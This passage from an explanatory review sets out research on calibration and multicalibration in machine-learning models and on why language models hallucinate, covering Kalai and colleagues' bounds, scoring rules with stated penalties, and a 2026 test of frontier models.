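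In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reported that ordinary training often fails to give multicalibration. Their experiments used linear models on tabular data, and ResNet and DistilBERT on images and text. They propose a second stage of loss minimization, which corrects the forecasts with shallow decision trees that use the forecast and the group memberships as inputs. If repeating this stage would lower the squared loss by at most δ, the multicalibration error is at most √δ, apart from rounding. The reasoning is close to the 2023 proof, but Jin and colleagues check the condition by running the stage again, and it held on all their datasets.

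*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tree-based correction that Meta applies to hundreds of production models. On one internal platform, it lowered cross-entropy for 88.7 percent of more than 120 models. By the logic of the theorem, slightly larger models could have reached a lower loss than those models did. In live comparisons on another platform, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models, so general miscalibration is unlikely to account for all of the gain.

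### Evidence from language models

For language models, the most extensive evidence concerns calibration over whole datasets rather than within groups. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which are pretrained on text but not trained further, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

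The proposed explanation extends the idea that a miscalibrated model's loss could easily be reduced. Nakkiran and colleagues cite the 2023 theorem as partial support. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right for only 60 percent of them. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the cross-entropy. To learn this adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before it produces the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard when it reasons step by step, and base models were indeed poorly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems. Several steps in this explanation remain unproved.

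Training on human preferences or rewards replaces cross-entropy with other objectives, so the argument no longer applies. Many models trained this way were overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a third version also trained on preferences.

Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why image classifiers are less reliably calibrated. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new data rises, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. This might explain some of the errors Hansen and colleagues found in image models.

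Good calibration on a whole dataset can hide large differences between groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language. The theorem guarantees little for a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text, because that language has little effect on the average loss.

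Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that a score calibrated within each topic can still be miscalibrated for groups of answers within a topic. The score was a separate estimate of whether an answer from the model Qwen3-8B is correct, so the results are not direct evidence about the model's own probabilities. After calibration by topic, computer-security answers with scores between 70 and 80 percent had an average score of 76.1 percent, and 74.7 percent of them were correct. But only 50.0 percent were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest, though the two groups had almost the same average score. Calibrating on groups based on the reasoning as well as on topic lowered the squared loss by 4.5 to 15.0 percent across four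 benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

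## How did calibration become part of Kalai's explanation of hallucination?

A language model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to generate it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first posted in 2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that a model whose probabilities are good enough for prediction will produce falsehoods when it generates text. Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that makes up such sentences from the same probabilities will mostly produce false ones, because few combinations of person, food, place and day are true.

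Weather forecasts show the same gap. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent every day. A forecaster who reports 30 percent is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who has to announce "rain" or "dry", and picks "rain" at random 30 percent of the time, is wrong on 42 percent of days. Always announcing "dry" would be wrong on only 30 percent.

### Calibration over facts

Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information, not words. Older trigram models, which choose each word based on the two before it, are naturally calibrated on words but mostly produce gibberish. There are also many ways to word the same fact. Kalai and Vempala therefore group texts by the factoid they contain, meaning a claim that may be true or false. A model is calibrated if the factoids it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in natural text.

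Suppose a model generates each of four claims about someone's lunch with probability 0.1 percent, and generates no other claim with that probability. One claim is true and makes up 0.4 percent of natural text, while the other three are false and never occur. The four claims' average frequency in natural text is 0.1 percent, which matches the model's probability, so the model is calibrated on them even though three quarters of its output about this lunch is false. This definition of calibration compares the model's output with natural text and does not involve the model's confidence that a claim is true.

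To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group factoids that the model gives similar probabilities, and replace each factoid's frequency in natural text with its group's average. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match these averages. It is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1.

### A lower bound on false statements

The main result assumes ideal conditions. The training documents are independent samples of natural text, each contains at most one factoid, and all the factoids in them are true. The facts are also arbitrary, so the training data give no clue as to which unseen factoids are true. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

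hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. The term e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods.

In an example with a million documents, M = 0.2, a miscalibration of 0.03, δ = 0.01 and at most one fact per million falsehoods, the last two terms are 0.0003 and about 0.0062. With 99 percent probability, at least 16.3 percent of the model's outputs are hallucinations.

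The proof begins with an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If the training documents are placed in random order, the last one contains a new fact exactly when that fact appears in none of the others. If 20 percent of the documents contain a fact found in no other document, about 20 percent of future documents should contain a fact that was not in the training data.

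A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to factoids absent from its training data. Averaging within groups could shift some of that probability to facts in the training data, but the expected shift is at most the ratio of those facts to unseen factoids, which is tiny. Since nearly all unseen factoids are false and the training data doesn't show which are true, almost all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

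This lower bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most M. In their example, the model repeats a random training fact 80 percent of the time and picks a random unseen factoid the other 20 percent. A model that only repeated training facts would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be about 0.2 if one groups factoids by exact probability, which is enough to reduce the lower bound to zero.

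The bound predicts different hallucination rates for different kinds of information. If half the training posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half the lunch posts it generates. There is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules it can learn. Nor is there one for references to books and articles, which usually appear many times, for example on authors' websites and in publication indexes. But invented references were one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination, and Kalai had co-written a 2023 study of them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

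The bound also weakens when the facts are less arbitrary. In the simplest version, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. A more general version lets some be up to r times as likely as the average, but it multiplies the third term by r. Predictable habits, such as eating the same lunch every day, can make r very large, and a model that learned those habits might hallucinate less.

### From facts to a single threshold

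In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to other errors and allowed for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know". They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Both papers compare generating text with classifying text as valid or invalid.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Half the test cases for the classifier are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model itself serves as the classifier, which accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of cases it gets wrong, the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

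err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

In this formula, δ measures miscalibration and is not a failure probability. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

In an example with 1,000 people whom natural text mentions equally often, always with their correct birthday, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. A model always gives the correct birthday for 800 of these people. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which puts every date below the threshold. The classifier wrongly rejects those 200 people's true birthdays, so err_iiv is 0.1. The texts above the threshold have a total probability of 0.8 under both distributions, so δ is 0. The bound is 0.2 − 0.0027, or about 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is about 0.199.

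The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. An error that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but the model generates it with at least twice that probability. Valid texts that the classifier rejects lie below the threshold, where a calibrated model assigns the same total probability as the training distribution. The model gives each valid text there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest goes to errors.

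### Why training should make δ small

Suppose the model becomes more cautious and gives the 800 known birthdays a total probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for everyone else. Its error rate falls to about 5 percent, but δ rises to 0.15, and this raises the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. If one multiplies every probability above the threshold by a factor s and rescales the total to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. So whenever δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. Here, moving the total for known birthdays back to 0.8 lowers it by about 0.14.

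Kalai and colleagues conclude that training should make δ small if the class of models can approximate this rescaling. Their argument resembles the loss-reduction step in the 2023 theorem on neural networks. Like that theorem, it concerns the loss on the whole distribution. A model that memorizes its training examples can have a low training loss without being calibrated on new text.

The two papers also prove a version of the once-seen-fact bound that covers prompts and abstentions. In this version, a fact counts as seen once if its prompt receives an actual answer exactly once in training. With 99 percent probability, the error rate is at least the share of such facts minus δ and two correction terms. One of these terms, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is about 0.12 when N is a million. With a share of 0.2, 364 wrong answers per question and δ = 0.03, the bound is only about 0.05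 for a million examples but about 0.16 for a billion.

Some results in these papers do not require calibration. If each question has exactly one valid answer and the model cannot abstain, the δ term disappears. For example, suppose a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model predicts from only the previous two words, which are the same in both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, its error rate is therefore at least one half, whether or not it is calibrated.

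### How the papers connect

Kalai's papers use calibration in three senses:

| | What it compares | Where the two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration, Błasiok and colleagues | Forecast probabilities and actual outcomes | Within every group in a collection |
| Calibration over facts, Kalai and Vempala | How often the model and natural text make a claim | On average, among claims with similar model probabilities |
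| Threshold calibration, Kalai and colleagues | Total probability under the model and the training distribution | Over all texts above one threshold |

Kalai and Vempala cite the 2023 neural-network paper as an argument that calibration is a by-product of minimizing cross-entropy, but note that its results concern a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. They also cite it in a footnote on adjustments that both calibrate a predictor and improve its accuracy. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues instead cite *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, a 2023 paper by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran that Kalai did not co-write. None of the three hallucination papers cites *Omnipredictors*.

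In a corollary, Kalai and Vempala give a separate bound on hallucination for each type of fact, such as article references or social media posts. Each bound depends on the miscalibration within that type. This is the closest the hallucination bounds come to multicalibration, but none of them uses its guarantees for overlapping groups.

### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the once-seen-fact bound in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts seen once increased. They also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus. This halved hallucination in some cases and had the greatest effect when many facts appeared only once. Kalai and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that this work "largely corroborates"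 the relationship.

The simulations also showed that the total amount of miscalibration does not determine the hallucination rate. When hallucination fell without deliberate reweighting, the drop depended on how miscalibration differed between the model's high-probability and low-probability claims. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee it. In the birthday example, a model might give the known birthdays a total probability of only 0.6 and spread the other 0.4 evenly over all the dates for the other 200 people. Its miscalibration over facts would be 0.2 with claims grouped by their exact probability, but its error rate would be about 40 percent, twice that of the calibrated model.

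It is harder to check whether real base models are calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure may be intractable to compute, since it requires grouping every possible wording of a claim. They point to OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But those plots show the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers, not to free text. The 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues comes closer because it groups sampled answers by meaning, but it compares the model's confidence in an answer with whether the answer is correct, not with how often people write it.

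Kalai and colleagues also warn against measuring hallucination by ordinary calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A model that reports 0 percent confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the maximum error if they are all correct. The claim that calibrated models must hallucinate therefore does not apply to a model whose stated confidence is accurate.

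Other theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion without relying on calibration. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) formalized a trade-off between avoiding invalid outputs and producing the full range of valid ones. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must fail at one or the other.

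### Abstaining and stated penalties

Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucination is not inevitable, despite the title of the first paper. They give the example of a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated to ordinary text, where people don't answer nearly every question with "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

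Training after pretraining can therefore reduce hallucination by giving up this kind of calibration. However, most benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and abstentions earn 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

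Kalai and his coauthors propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70 percent chance has an expected score of −0.2.

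A model does as well as it can at every stated threshold if it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala presented behavioral calibration as a remedy for the overconfidence that post-training encourages.

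This policy resembles an omnipredictor, which also supports good decisions under many losses through simple post-processing. The model's chance of being right corresponds to the forecast, and the stated threshold determines the action. Kalai and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the resemblance is limited. The policy's losses differ only in the penalty for an error, there is no comparison class of rival policies, and nothing guarantees that training will produce a model that can judge its chance of being right.

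In a test reported in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions in February 2026. The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Fewer than 75 percent of their answers were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9.

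They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination: having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. When the questions did not state the scoring rule, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5. A developer who judged models by accuracy alone would have rejected the method. When the questions stated penalties, it improved every model's score. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

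When the stated penalty was zero, the instructions called for a best guess, so the method chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This also improved the scores slightly. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model would still have to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do.
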